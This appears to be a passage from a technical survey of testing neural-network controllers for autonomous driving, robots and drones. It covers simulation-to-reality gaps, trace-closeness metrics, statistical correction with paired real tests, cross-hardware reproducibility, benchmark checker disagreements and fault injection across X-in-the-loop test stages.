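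These percentages are very uncertain. Even if all 23 runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 24 to 91 percent for the first figure and 68 to 99.8 percent for the second. But the runs repeat only seven tests, and the 62.5 percent comes from two of them. Still, those two had the highest shares of unsafe runs, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 21. The experiment is decent evidence that simulated failures are worth trying on a track, but it can't give a failure rate for other junctions or for driving software newer than the 2019 version of Apollo in the car.

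Even with a 93.3 percent match on passing tests, simulation could miss most of the real failures. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,270 passing tests were unsafe in reality, that would be about 85 tests, compared with about 16 unsafe tests among the 26 that failed in simulation. The true number may be much lower than 85, because ten of the 15 runs came from tests chosen for being close to failures. A better estimate would require running a random sample of the passing tests in reality.

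In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car kept a larger distance than the simulated one. But in one run of M3, the robustness was 3.91 metres lower than in simulation, a drop larger than any of the seven simulated margins. A tester who required enough margin to cover that drop would have rejected all seven tests.

Part of the difference came from the track equipment, since a person started the dummy by hand after a countdown. For four runs, Fremont and colleagues therefore measured the dummy's movements and simulated those instead. The simulated car still took a different path, turning more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope precisely. Fremont and colleagues attribute the collision to Apollo's failure to detect the dummy for at least a second, and four of the other five unsafe runs to its planning, which kept switching between yielding and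 going first.

### How often researchers compare verdicts

Comparisons like this are still rare. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies, published since 2018, of the simulation gap in driving tests. While 132 of them compare simulation with reality directly, they mostly compare sensor data or the car's path. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight report pass/fail or disengagement rates. There is slightly more relevant evidence than those eight studies, because the review counts the pedestrian experiment under collisions.

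About three-quarters of the studies try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, for example by making simulated camera images more realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that reducing one difference doesn't show that simulated and real tests give the same verdicts. A more realistic image matters for a test only if it changes what the car does, and most of the studies don't measure enough to show whether it does.

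### Simulators that disagree

Comparing two simulators is much cheaper than renting a test track. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) ran the same scenarios for a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Tests in both exposed weaknesses, but the safety violations and the movements of the cars and pedestrians differed notably between the two. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows one lane-keeping controller taking visibly different paths along the same road in three simulators. At least one simulator in each comparison must be wrong, but the disagreement alone is not enough to identify which.

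Testers can give priority to failures that appear in several simulators. Suppose three simulators, with independent errors, each report a false alarm on 20 percent of harmless tests and detect a real failure 80 percent of the time. If a failure counts only when all three report it, false alarms fall to 0.8 percent, but the tester misses about half of the real failures. If one report is enough, the tester catches 99 percent of the real failures but gets false alarms on 49 percent of the harmless tests. The stricter rule makes sense for choosing a few expensive track tests, and the looser one for a search that should miss as few failures as possible. Both rules work less well in practice because simulators often share simplifications. For example, if all three leave out the same slope, their agreement is not evidence about the slope's effect.

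A simulated test can also pass on one run and fail on the next when nothing has been changed. Such tests are called flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1 to 5 percent of its simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists causes for a mobile robot, including variation in the neural network's computation time and delays in messages between programs.

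The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, which is reasonable when building a dataset but risky when testing safety. The simulator in the pedestrian experiment was deterministic, yet five identical simulations gave different paths, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues suggest that widely varying results may mean the driving software is too sensitive to small changes. If so, the real car may be just as erratic.

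Flakiness is separate from the simulation gap, but it makes the gap harder to measure. In the four re-simulated runs, the worst differences in position or timing between the real and simulated paths averaged 5 to 11 metres or seconds. The worst differences between repeated simulations of the same run averaged 1 to 4. For one run these averages were 5.1 and 3.3, so a single simulation would have been a poor basis for judging the simulator. Real runs also vary, with M2 showing a range of almost 11 metres, so testers need to repeat both the real and the simulated runs.

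### When two traces count as close

To apply a simulated verdict to the real system, a tester needs a limit on how far the simulated and real traces can differ. Comparing them moment by moment is too strict. If the real gearbox shifts from second to third a hundredth of a second late, the traces differ by a whole gear during that time, although the delay may be harmless.

Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore allow a small shift in time, $\tau$, as well as a small difference in value, $\varepsilon$. Two traces $y$ and $y'$ are $(\tau, \varepsilon)$-close if for every time $t$ in one trace there is a time $s$ in the other such that

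$$|t - s| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \|y(t) - y'(s)\| \le \varepsilon$$

The condition must hold from $y$ to $y'$ and from $y'$ to $y$. Two systems are $(\tau, \varepsilon)$-close if their traces are close for every permitted starting state and input. A larger time shift $\tau$ usually allows a smaller difference in value $\varepsilon$. The late gearbox is close to the punctual one with $\tau = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, but with no time shift, $\varepsilon$ must be 1.

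Abbas and colleagues measure closeness with the search methods used to find counterexamples. They fix $\tau$, guess an $\varepsilon$, and search for an input on which the two systems differ by more than $\varepsilon$. They raise $\varepsilon$ if they find one and lower it if they don't. With $\tau$ at 0.01 seconds, they got an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.72 between a detailed model of an engine's fuel control and a simplified version of it. That difference is very large, since the system's main output, the normalised air-to-fuel ratio, should be 1.

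The method needs only the outputs of both systems, so one of them could be real hardware. But the search can miss the worst input, so the true $\varepsilon$ may be larger than the measured one.

### How a pass carries over

Suppose that the real and simulated signals never differ by more than 0.02 at the same moment, with no time shift. If the requirement compares a signal with a fixed limit, its margin also differs by at most 0.02. The minimums, maximums and sign changes in the robustness calculation can't increase the largest difference, so for the whole requirement

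$$|\rho_{\text{real}} - \rho_{\text{sim}}| \le 0.02$$

A simulated robustness above 0.02 therefore guarantees a real pass.

A margin equal to the signal error is enough only if the terms in the requirement change no faster than the signals. The chasing-cars requirement on the gap $y_5 - y_4$ doesn't meet this condition. Both positions can be wrong by 0.02 in opposite directions, so the test needs a margin of 0.04. If a requirement limits the square of a speed, an error of 0.02 at a speed of 30 changes the squared value by about 1.2.

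A time shift also changes the time windows to check in simulation. If the real signal must stay in range from second $a$ to second $b$, the simulated one must stay in range from $a - \tau$ to $b + \tau$. If the real signal must reach a value sometime between $a$ and $b$, the simulated one must reach it between $a + \tau$ and $b - \tau$. One of the transmission inputs described earlier passed AT1 only because the car exceeded the speed limit just after the window ended. A real car that ran slightly ahead of the simulation could fail on the same input.

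When one window starts from an event inside another, both ends can shift, so the adjustment is $2\tau$. The magnet's settling requirement shows this. Let $m = w - E$ be the permitted error minus the actual error, and suppose that the real and simulated traces of $m$ are close with $\tau = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. The real magnet is sure to pass if the simulated one meets the stricter requirement

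$$\mathbf{G}_{[0.95,\,37.05]}\Big(m < 0.02 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,1.9]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,1.1]}\,(m > 0.02)\Big)$$

The simulated magnet has 1.9 seconds to recover instead of 2, and must then stay in the band for 1.1 seconds instead of 1. At reference 2, the band shrinks from 0.065 to 0.045 on each side. The simulation must run for 40.05 seconds because the last recovery can end that late. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (2014) gives general rules for rewriting requirements like this.

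The guarantee assumes that the limits hold for every permitted input and for the controller under test. A retrained controller may take the plant into states where the simulator is less accurate, so the tester has to measure the gap between simulator and plant again. The traces are also sampled, and *Sound Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Araujo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) shows that a sound verdict depends on the sampling rate and on how the system moves. A magnet that moves at most 1 unit per second, sampled every hundredth of a second, can be up to 0.005 units from its position at the nearest sample, so the test needs that much extra margin.

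Another weakness of $(\tau, \varepsilon)$-closeness is that it matches each moment separately. If a real motor shaft trembles rapidly and the simulated one makes a single swing within the permitted time shift, every point on one trace may still have a match on the other. The Skorokhod metric prevents this by requiring the matched moments to stay in order. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) proves that if one trace meets a requirement, any trace within distance $\delta$ of it meets a version of the requirement relaxed according to $\delta$.

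Using this metric, Fremont and colleagues measured distances of 5 to 11 between real and simulated paths. Their largest simulated margin was 3.45 metres, so this argument doesn't show that any of their simulated passes would hold for the real car. They conclude that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

Randomness makes the argument harder still, because there may be no fixed $\varepsilon$ that covers every run. *Temporal and Spatial Fault Detection for Connected Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Araujo, Mousavi and Nejati, compares the distribution of the outputs at each moment instead of single traces. This is useful for detecting faults, but matching distributions don't guarantee that a pass rate measured in simulation will hold in reality. Suppose one magnet is outside its band for the whole run in 10 percent of runs, and another is outside it at a random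 10 percent of moments in every run. Their distributions are identical at each moment, but if the magnet must never leave the band, the first passes 90 percent of its runs and the second almost none.

### Estimating the gap from a few real runs

A tester who wants to know a failure rate can compare the real and simulated rates directly. Zhao and colleagues call a simulator faithful for this purpose if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance, at a chosen level of confidence. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). With a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a required confidence of 95 percent, the simulator fails because the calculated confidence is only 83 percent.

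Another 2,000 simulated runs would raise the 83 percent to only 84 if the simulated rate stayed at 2.25 percent, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 real situations. In the example, an improved simulator with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs just passes the check. Zhao and colleagues then run it 50,000 times and get a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.7 to 3.0 percent for the simulated rate. The real estimate of 3.4 percent lies outside this interval, and the check allowed an error of 2 points either way, so the narrow interval gives little indication of how precisely the real rate is known.

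Simulated and real pass rates can also be similar overall but differ widely in particular situations. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) estimates how this gap varies from one situation to another. For each situation, the tester works out which real pass rates are plausible given the few real runs, and records the largest gap between any of them and the simulated rate. For example, if a robot passes nine of ten real runs, its true pass rate could plausibly be from 61 to 99 percent. If its simulated rate is 95 percent, the tester records the 34-point gap between 95 and 61 instead of the observed gap of 5 points. Sorting the recorded gaps gives a curve from which the tester can read, for instance, a gap that 95 percent of new situations should not exceed.

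The method works for any simulator, but its formal guarantee needs a lot of data. For a 95 percent reading, with 90 percent confidence in each situation's range and 95 percent confidence overall, the paper's formula guarantees coverage of only 32 percent of new situations if the tester has data from 100 situations, and 88 percent with data from 10,000. The guarantee also requires that the situations be independent draws from the same distribution as future ones, that each have more than one real run, and that the measure of the gap between simulated and real results be continuous. The paper demonstrates the method on language models that imitate survey respondents, where real answers are plentiful, but few robotics teams could run real tests in 10,000 situations.

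A simulation-gap function limits the difference between the simulated and real plant for each state and control action, so the limit can be small on a straight road and large in a sharp turn. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) try every action from closely spaced states, repeat each trial 1,000 times, and fit a function above the observed differences. They then add allowances for random variation and for states between those tested.

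Researchers tested a new gap function on a small wheeled robot. A controller designed with an earlier gap function, which ignored randomness, led to 44 collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, while one designed with the new function led to none. The paper gives a 95.95 percent guarantee, but only for the robot's average path, and the guarantee depends on limits for the variance and rate of change that the researchers estimated from data. The proof also bounds the chance of error for only one state and action at a time, which is weaker than a bound that covers all of them at once.

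The function is also very conservative. It allows an error of about 0.11 in the robot's position at each time step, more than ten times the distance the robot can move in that time under the equations that model it. The experiment measured the gap between those equations and a more detailed simulator, not between a simulator and a real robot. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real data to future work.

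### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

A biased simulator can still be useful if the tester knows the size of its bias. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to robot tests. The tester runs many tests in simulation only, and a smaller random selection both in simulation and on the real robot. The estimated real pass rate is the simulated pass rate plus the average difference in the paired tests:

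$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\text{real}_i - \text{sim}_i)$$

A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose a robot passes 900 of 1,000 simulated tests, and 50 further tests, run both ways, give these results:

| | Real pass | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | 39 | 5 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 5 |

In the 50 paired tests, the robot passes 44 in simulation and 40 in reality, so the correction is −4/50, or −8 points. The estimate is 90 − 8 = 82 percent, with a 95 percent interval of ± 9.5 points by the usual approximation. The 50 real tests alone would give 80 ± 11.1. A tester using only real tests would need about 68 to get an interval as narrow as the combined one, so the simulations replaced roughly 18 real tests.

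The saving depends on how often the real and simulated verdicts agree on individual tests. If they were unrelated, the correction would be so noisy that the combined estimate would be worse than the 50 real tests alone, unless the tester gave the simulations less weight. The paired tests also have to be randomly selected from the situations the estimate is meant to cover. The seven pedestrian tests wouldn't qualify, because the researchers chose them for being failures, near-failures or clear passes.

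The method is much less useful when failures are rare. Every real failure happens in a test that the simulator either fails or passes, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \;\le\; p_{\text{sim}} + P(\text{simulated pass and real failure})$$

More simulations can reduce the uncertainty about $p_{\text{sim}}$, but only paired tests show how often the simulator passes a test that the real system fails. By the zero-failure formula, 50 paired tests without such a case give a 95 percent upper limit of about 6 percent on that probability. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million such tests, as many as it would take to show a failure rate that low on the real system without a simulator. Simulation can support a claim of a very low failure rate only with other evidence that the simulator is accurate, such as checks of its physical models. Zhao and colleagues say that such evidence has to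 be combined with the test results, but leave the method to future work.

### How much detail a simulator needs

Detail in a simulator helps when it concerns something that affects the verdict, such as tyre grip, sensor delay or the limits of a motor, but a more detailed simulator does not always give better evidence. In the pedestrian experiment, the simulator's makers collected hundreds of gigabytes of scans and photographs and built a model that was meant to include every bump and crack in the road. The simulated car still turned too sharply, and the real one still failed to see a pedestrian.

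A more detailed simulator also takes more computing time. In ten hours, a tester could do 36,000 runs on a simple simulator that takes one second per run, or 120 runs on a detailed one that takes five minutes. If no run fails, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.008 percent for the simple simulator and 2.5 percent for the detailed one. Even if the simple simulator misses failures that occur in 1 percent of real runs, correcting for that error raises its limit to only about 1 percent, which is still lower than the detailed simulator's limit would be if it had no error. However, the tester needs real tests to find the size of the simple simulator's error.

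The accuracy a simulator needs depends on the decision it informs. A search for faults needs the least, because a tester can check each reported failure on the real system. If 2 percent of tests were unsafe on the track as well, a crew running 25 randomly chosen tests a day would expect one failure every two days. At the rate in the pedestrian experiment, 25 runs of tests that had failed in simulation would produce about 16 failures. The simulator was accurate enough to find faults, even though it was off by metres. Methods that combine simulators needing little computation with ones needing much more, which *SimFusion* (2026) applies to driving tests, also suit fault searches.

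As with the world models described earlier, a simulator can show which of two controllers is better even if both simulated pass rates are wrong. The comparison fails if the error favours one controller. For example, too much simulated tyre grip helps a controller that brakes late more than one that brakes early.

A pass/fail result is reliable only if the simulation error is smaller than the margin between the output and its limit. A simple simulator may therefore be enough for a test that passes by 10 metres but not for one that passes by 10 centimetres. To estimate risk, the simulator also has to produce failures about as often as reality does. If it wrongly turned one pass in 1,000 into a failure, that would hardly affect a search for faults, but it would make an estimate of a one-in-a-million failure rate about a thousand times too high. Missing a real hazard is worse than raising a false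 alarm, because a missed hazard can kill someone, while a false alarm only takes engineers some time to investigate.

A tester can find out which simulator details affect the verdicts by changing them one at a time and rerunning the same tests. If adding 50 milliseconds of sensor delay changes many verdicts, the real delay is worth measuring accurately. If changing the road texture changes no verdicts, the tester can keep the texture simple for this controller, though a retrained network may respond to it differently.

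## Running the same tests on different platforms

Testers often have to run the same test suite on different hardware, in a different simulator or on a different controller. A developer may train a network on a data-centre GPU and then run it on a small chip inside the product. A laboratory may want to repeat a published test in its own simulator, and a buyer may want to give the same tests to several vendors' controllers.

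| Move | What changes | What should still agree |
|---|---|---|
| Same controller, other hardware | Chip, compiler, number format, computing time | Commands, apart from rounding, and nearly all verdicts |
| Same tests, other simulator | The program that calculates the plant's motion | Verdicts that aren't close to a limit |
| Same tests, another vendor's controller | The controller | Inputs, plant and acceptance rule |

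### Why one network gives different numbers

A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, and a computer rounds the result of each step, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep about seven digits in the common 32-bit format, but one layer of a network can add thousands of products. A GPU splits such a sum among many processing units, and the split depends on the GPU model and its software.

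Compilers, which translate a program into instructions for a particular chip, cause further differences. One compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction that rounds once, while another may use two instructions that each round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the order of operations can even change at random between runs.

Small chips often use 8-bit numbers to save memory and power, which leaves 256 possible values. Spread over the magnet's current range of −1 to 4 amperes, these values are about 0.02 amperes apart, so rounding can change a current by up to 0.01 amperes. The equation in the lab handout implies that a constant error of that size would move a magnet resting at height 2 by about 0.02, almost a third of the permitted error of 0.065.

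Hardware also affects when an action arrives. If a controller has to act every 10 milliseconds, a network that takes 5 milliseconds on a workstation but 15 on the product's chip will miss its deadlines on the chip, even if it computes the same commands.

### How feedback damps or amplifies a difference

Suppose rounding changes every action by one ten-millionth. In the toy plant from the first section, controller A halves the error at each step, so it also halves any earlier difference, and the accumulated difference never exceeds two ten-millionths. In a plant that doubles every difference, the same rounding produces a gap of 0.1 after 20 steps. Contact between objects can amplify differences in this way. For example, a gripper that closes slightly to the left may push a cup over instead of lifting it.

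*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing only the CPU or only the GPU in four simulated robot benchmarks. The controller, random seed, starting state and code stayed the same.

| Benchmark and controller | Other CPU, same GPU model | Other GPU, same CPU model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT | Simulator state differed in 10 of 10 tasks, images and actions in 5 | Actions differed from step 10 |
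| CALVIN, GR-1 | No difference in 50 test sequences | Actions differed from step 0 |
| SimplerEnv, CogACT | Actions differed from step 0, success signal from step 38 | Actions differed from step 0, but both runs failed |
| RoboCasa, StarVLA | Simulator state differed at once, success signal from step 19 | Actions differed from the first steps, success signal from step 18 |

In one LIBERO task with a bowl, changing the CPU slightly changed the simulator's state at step 0. The camera images stayed identical until step 54 and the robot's actions until step 58. The success signals differed at step 88. The difference grew mainly where the bowl touched other objects. These demonstrations cover only a few tasks, so they don't show how often a change of hardware changes whether a test passes.

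Jiang and colleagues got bit-for-bit identical results when they repeated a run on the same machine. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same pattern with simulated agents that learn in a shared space. One configuration gave 1.604167 collisions in both runs on one type of processor and 2 in both runs on another. When the researchers ran all 832 configurations twice on a mixed cluster, the two runs gave different results for 443 of them.

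But a fixed seed doesn't always make runs repeatable. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), a robot controller succeeded in 14 of 16 episodes of a task with butter. A rerun with the same weights and seeds succeeded in only 8, a difference that would be significant under a standard test (p = 0.031). If the researchers had adjusted the controller between the two runs, they would probably have blamed the adjustment. They suspect the GPU simulation but haven't isolated the cause. *GzDRL* (2026) shows that such variation is avoidable, at least on fixed hardware. Five training runs with the same seed in its modified simulator produced learning curves that coincided.

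Some outputs are more sensitive to the platform than others. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) reports one similarity score that was identical on four types of GPU. But when the project sorted robot images into a fixed set of codes, 2.5 to 8 percent of the 10,240 assignments differed between two GPU types. A small numerical change can flip a choice between two nearly equal options but may hardly move an average.

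Jiang and colleagues distinguish four levels of agreement: identical bits, the same verdict in each episode, the same overall score, and results that are statistically compatible under the same documented procedure. They recommend the last for comparisons across hardware. That makes sense for comparing success rates. In a safety test, however, an input whose verdict depends on the CPU deserves attention because it is probably close to a failure. *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026) checked three borderline episodes on two generations of GPU, and one succeeded on the older and failed on the newer. The researchers then compared results only within one machine. For a product, at least the passes closest to failure need to be rerun on the chip customers will use.

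### What a portable test has to state

A portable test has to include everything that could change the verdict, including anything the original software set automatically. Here is one for the magnet, using the three reference values from the first section.

```
plant        M = 3 kg, alpha = 15, beta = 12, g = 9.8 m/s^2
             current limited to -1 to 4 A
solver       Heun's method, fixed step of 0.001 s
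signals      Ref (input, m), Pos (output, m), Current (command, A)
range        1 <= Ref <= 3
start        Pos = 1.2, speed = 0
             controller memory: Pos = 1.2, Current = 1.534
input        Ref = 1.2 from t = 0
             Ref = 2.8 from t = 13.33 s
             Ref = 1.9 from t = 26.67 s
             constant between jumps, new value applies at the jump
controller   runs every 0.01 s from t = 0
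             Current stays constant until the next run
clock        simulated time stops while the controller computes
noise        none, so no random seed
recording    every 0.01 s from t = 0 to t = 40 s (4,001 samples)
             17 significant digits, Pos linear between samples
rule         w = 0.005 + 0.03 * |Ref|,  E = |Pos - Ref|
             G[1,37]( E > w  ->  F[0,2] G[0,1] (E < w) )
             applies at every moment, window ends included
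verdict      robustness above 0.002: pass
             robustness below -0.002: fail
             anything else: unresolved
```

The ARCH-COMP report gives the range, running time, sampling step and formula, but no unit for the height and no starting state. The plant values come from the lab handout, and the rest were chosen for this example. If gravity is 9.8 and time is in seconds, height must be in metres, so this magnet floats one to three metres above its coil. Anyone who read the numbers as centimetres and built a desktop version would be testing a very different plant.

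The test needs exact jump times because a third of 40 seconds isn't a whole number of samples. If the test specified only "three equal parts", one simulator might change the reference at sample 1,333 and another at 1,334. The rule for values between jumps matters even more. In the transmission example, the same ten pedal values led to a pass with one interpolation method and a failure with another.

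If a test includes noise, the safest option is to store the noise values with the test instead of only a seed, because two random-number generators can turn the same seed into different numbers.

The tolerance of 0.002 is enough only if the recorded position, and therefore the robustness, differs by at most that much between platforms. A tester can check this by running a few reference tests on both platforms before trusting the rest. If the new simulator also shifts events in time, the test needs limits on both time and value, such as those in the (τ, ε)-closeness described in the previous section.

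### What the interface standards supply

Three existing standards cover parts of such a test.

The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a format for exchanging plant models. Each model comes as one file that contains the model's code and a list of its variables, with their types, starting values and, optionally, units. The file can include a solver, or the model can use the solver of the program that loads it. A model can conform to FMI and still have inaccurate physics. FMI also doesn't specify how often connected models exchange values, which is set in the loading program. Two laboratories can therefore load the same file and get different traces.

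OpenSCENARIO, a format from the automotive standards body ASAM, describes traffic situations but not the road, which has a separate format. A file can specify that a car cuts in when the gap falls below 20 metres. The XML version leaves the detailed vehicle physics to the simulator, so a car may brake harder in one simulator than in another during the same scenario. It also contains no rule for judging the result.

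ASAM XIL standardises how test software communicates with a test bench, whether the bench is a pure simulation or a rack of real hardware. The same script can set inputs, start a run and record signals on benches from different suppliers, and a mapping can link the script's signal names to those on each bench. XIL doesn't specify what to test or how closely the results from two benches must match.

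A tester who used all three would still have to write the acceptance rule, for example in signal temporal logic, and set the numerical tolerance and the time rules.

### When the competition's checker disagreed

The failures that ARCH-COMP's organisers check come from teams with different versions of MATLAB and Simulink. In 2026, the organisers' checker rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs to the engine benchmark because the throttle was at 61.2 degrees, and the requirement allows only values below that. Khandait and colleagues found that the original values had all been below the limit, but some were rounded up to 61.2 when they were exported to a text file with fewer digits to save space.

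Writing 17 significant digits would have prevented this, since that is enough to restore any standard 64-bit floating-point number exactly. In the fixed format, ten throttle values and one engine speed define the whole input, so a team could keep its files small by sending those eleven numbers instead of thousands of samples. The organisers could also end the permitted range at 61.1, so that no team has a reason to submit a value that rounding can make illegal.

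The other disagreement arose from how the tools interpret time. FalCAuN, the tool that learns a finite state machine, evaluates requirements mainly at its control points, which are 5 seconds apart for the chasing cars benchmark. One requirement for this benchmark, CC4, is that every 30-second window must contain the start of a stretch of at least 5 seconds in which the gap between two cars is 8 or more. Suppose the gap is large enough from second 11 to second 19. That stretch lasts 8 seconds but contains only one control point, at second 15. A check of the control points alone needs two in a row to detect a 5-second stretch, so it reports a violation, while a checker that looks at the whole trace reports a pass.

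Khandait and colleagues report that the checker didn't confirm FalCAuN's results for CC4, and say that they partly expected such mismatches. FalCAuN can account for the highest and lowest values between control points, but this fully solves the problem only when the time operators aren't nested, and those in CC4 are. Some disagreements remain unexplained. Part-X reported violations of two engine requirements in all ten trials for each, but the checker confirmed none of them.

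*ARCH-COMP 2021* (Ernst et al., 2021) reports most of these problems in its account of the first attempt to check the competition's results. The checker confirmed 12 of the 46 violations that FalCAuN reported for one transmission requirement and none of the 49 for another. A file in the shared repository gave the brake's upper limit as 350 instead of 325. The checker also used wrong time limits for a requirement, taken from one of the tools, so it rejected correct results from the others. Changing from one MATLAB release to the next apparently altered results too, but only by about one part in ten billion or less.

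The organisers also chose a tolerance that was too loose for the magnet. The checker confirmed a reported violation if the recomputed robustness was below 0.1, a tolerance Ernst et al. call somewhat loose. With the constants in the 2026 report, the robustness of the magnet's basic requirement can't exceed the permitted error, which is 0.095 at the highest reference. The checker would therefore have confirmed a reported violation even if the magnet had followed its reference perfectly.

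### Giving the same tests to several vendors

Controllers from different vendors rarely have the same interface. One may return joint angles in degrees and another speeds in radians per second, so each needs an adapter, and a mistake in the adapter can make a good controller fail the test. The "start" lines in the magnet test have this problem, because another vendor's controller may have a different memory or none at all. Instead of using those lines, a tester can hold the reference at 1.2 for some time before the test begins and ignore the behaviour in that period.

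Limits on running time must also match. When Jiang and colleagues reran several robot controllers on SimplerEnv, some scored differently from their published results, partly because the vendors had allowed more steps than the standard 60.

Public tests also let developers prepare for the exact test cases. LIBERO is meant to test whether a robot can follow written instructions. Jiang and colleagues built a small controller that can't read instructions and gave it each task's number instead. It came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four parts. On SimplerEnv, they trained four small networks on demonstrations recorded at almost exactly the test positions. Together, the networks succeeded in 91 of 96 episodes, compared with 92 for a general controller about 40 times the size of each network.

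A buyer can make this harder by publishing the rules and ranges but drawing new inputs for each comparison. When Jiang and colleagues moved the blocks in CALVIN to new positions within the range used in training, the leading controller they tested completed 3.14 tasks out of five, down from 4.17. However, drawing a new sample from LIBERO's narrow range of starting positions changed scores by less than one percentage point, so new inputs help only if they come from a wide enough range.

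### One drone, ten faults

Engineers usually move a controller towards the real world in stages, known as X-in-the-loop. Model-in-the-loop simulates everything, including the controller. Software-in-the-loop runs the real control code but simulates the chip and the physics. Hardware-in-the-loop runs the code on the real chip, connected to simulated physics. Physics-in-the-loop uses the complete real system. Engineers often assume that each stage catches everything the previous stage catches, and more.

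Mandrioli and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the Crazyflie, a small open-source drone. They put the same ten faults into its control software, one at a time, and had the drone take off and make a few 20-centimetre movements. Only four of the faults could exist in the model-in-the-loop version, so the comparison leaves that version out. The table shows on which platforms each fault disturbed the flight.

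| Fault | Software | Hardware | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor command always rounded to zero | yes | yes | yes |
| Starting position wrong by 1.5 m | yes | yes | yes |
| Inconsistent gyroscope data | yes | yes | yes |
| Bytes of the accelerometer reading swapped | yes | no | yes |
| Two gyroscope axes swapped | yes | no | yes |
| Clock running at 800 Hz instead of 1,000 | no | no | yes |
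| Motor command stored in one format, read in another | yes | yes | no |
| Position estimate timed by a sleep timer | yes | no | no |
| Camera measurement timed by a different clock | yes | no | no |
| Error in the equations of the position estimate | no | no | no |
| **Total** | **8** | **4** | **6** |

Hardware-in-the-loop testing found fewer faults than software-in-the-loop testing, although it used the real chip. To feed in simulated sensor readings, the researchers had to bypass the code that reads the motion sensor, and two of the faults were in that code. Both simulated set-ups missed the slow clock because the simulated physics ran on the same clock as the controller and slowed down with it, which doesn't happen in a real flight.

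Software-in-the-loop testing caught five of the six faults that disturbed the real flight, but it also raised three false alarms, two of them because the simulated chip kept time badly. Hardware-in-the-loop testing caught no fault that software-in-the-loop had missed, but it correctly passed the two cases affected by timing. The third false alarm is debatable because it revealed a real but harmless mistake in the code. The simulated set-ups read a wrong value that the real drone stores but never uses.

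Mandrioli and colleagues conclude that the set-ups form no strict hierarchy, and advise making them as different as possible rather than each as realistic as possible. Different set-ups also help engineers locate a fault, since they can look first at the parts that only the failing set-up includes. In this study, though, four faults caused test failures in software-in-the-loop but not in hardware-in-the-loop. Two were real sensor faults and two were timing errors of the simulated chip, and only a real flight showed which were dangerous.

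The set-ups don't form a hierarchy, partly because of how the researchers built them. They acknowledge that dedicated hardware could have fed signals to the chip without bypassing the sensor code, and that running the physics in real time would have exposed the slow clock. A more expensive hardware-in-the-loop rig might therefore have matched the real flights on all ten faults. The advice to vary the set-ups is most useful to teams that can't afford such a rig.

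The real flights were also noisy. Even without an added fault, 4 of 30 flights crashed immediately for no apparent reason. The researchers repeated flights that crashed immediately to rule out such chance crashes, but flew most of the others only once per fault, always with the same movements. The fault in the position equations did not disturb any of the flights, but it might matter in wind.

Mandrioli and colleagues' 2025 report on reproducing the results gives instructions for rerunning all 33 tests, with the code and flight data. A single ten-second flight can take up to 12 hours in software-in-the-loop and up to about two hours in hardware-in-the-loop. The report comes from the same researchers, so it isn't an independent replication. The drone's controller was hand-written, but a learned controller would depend on the same kind of sensor code, motor code and clocks, so the six faults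 in the sensor readings, motor commands and clock rate could affect it just as easily.

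## What inspecting the network adds

Black-box testing uses only the controller's inputs and outputs, even when its developer could inspect the network. A test therefore takes only as long as the simulation, however hard the network would be to analyse. A developer who retrains the network has to rerun the tests but doesn't have to rewrite them, and the vendor can keep the weights private. A closed-loop test also covers the whole system. Most of the faults that disturbed the Crazyflie drone's real flights were in the code for its sensors, motors and clock, and inspecting the network would not have revealed them.

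The main argument against relying on behaviour alone is that any list of runs leaves almost all permitted inputs untried. This is why the steam condenser's clean record in 2026 was misleading. Statistical bounds don't cover inputs that the tester never draws, such as one that triggers a failure somebody planted.

### Proving a requirement for the whole loop

Formal verification replaces single runs with sets of states. For a neural network in a closed loop, it works like this:

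1. Start with a box that contains every permitted starting state.
2. Calculate a range that contains every command the network can give for states in the box.
3. Calculate a set that contains every state the plant can reach in the next control period under any of those commands.
4. Compare this set with the requirement, then repeat from step 2 with the set of states at the end of the period.

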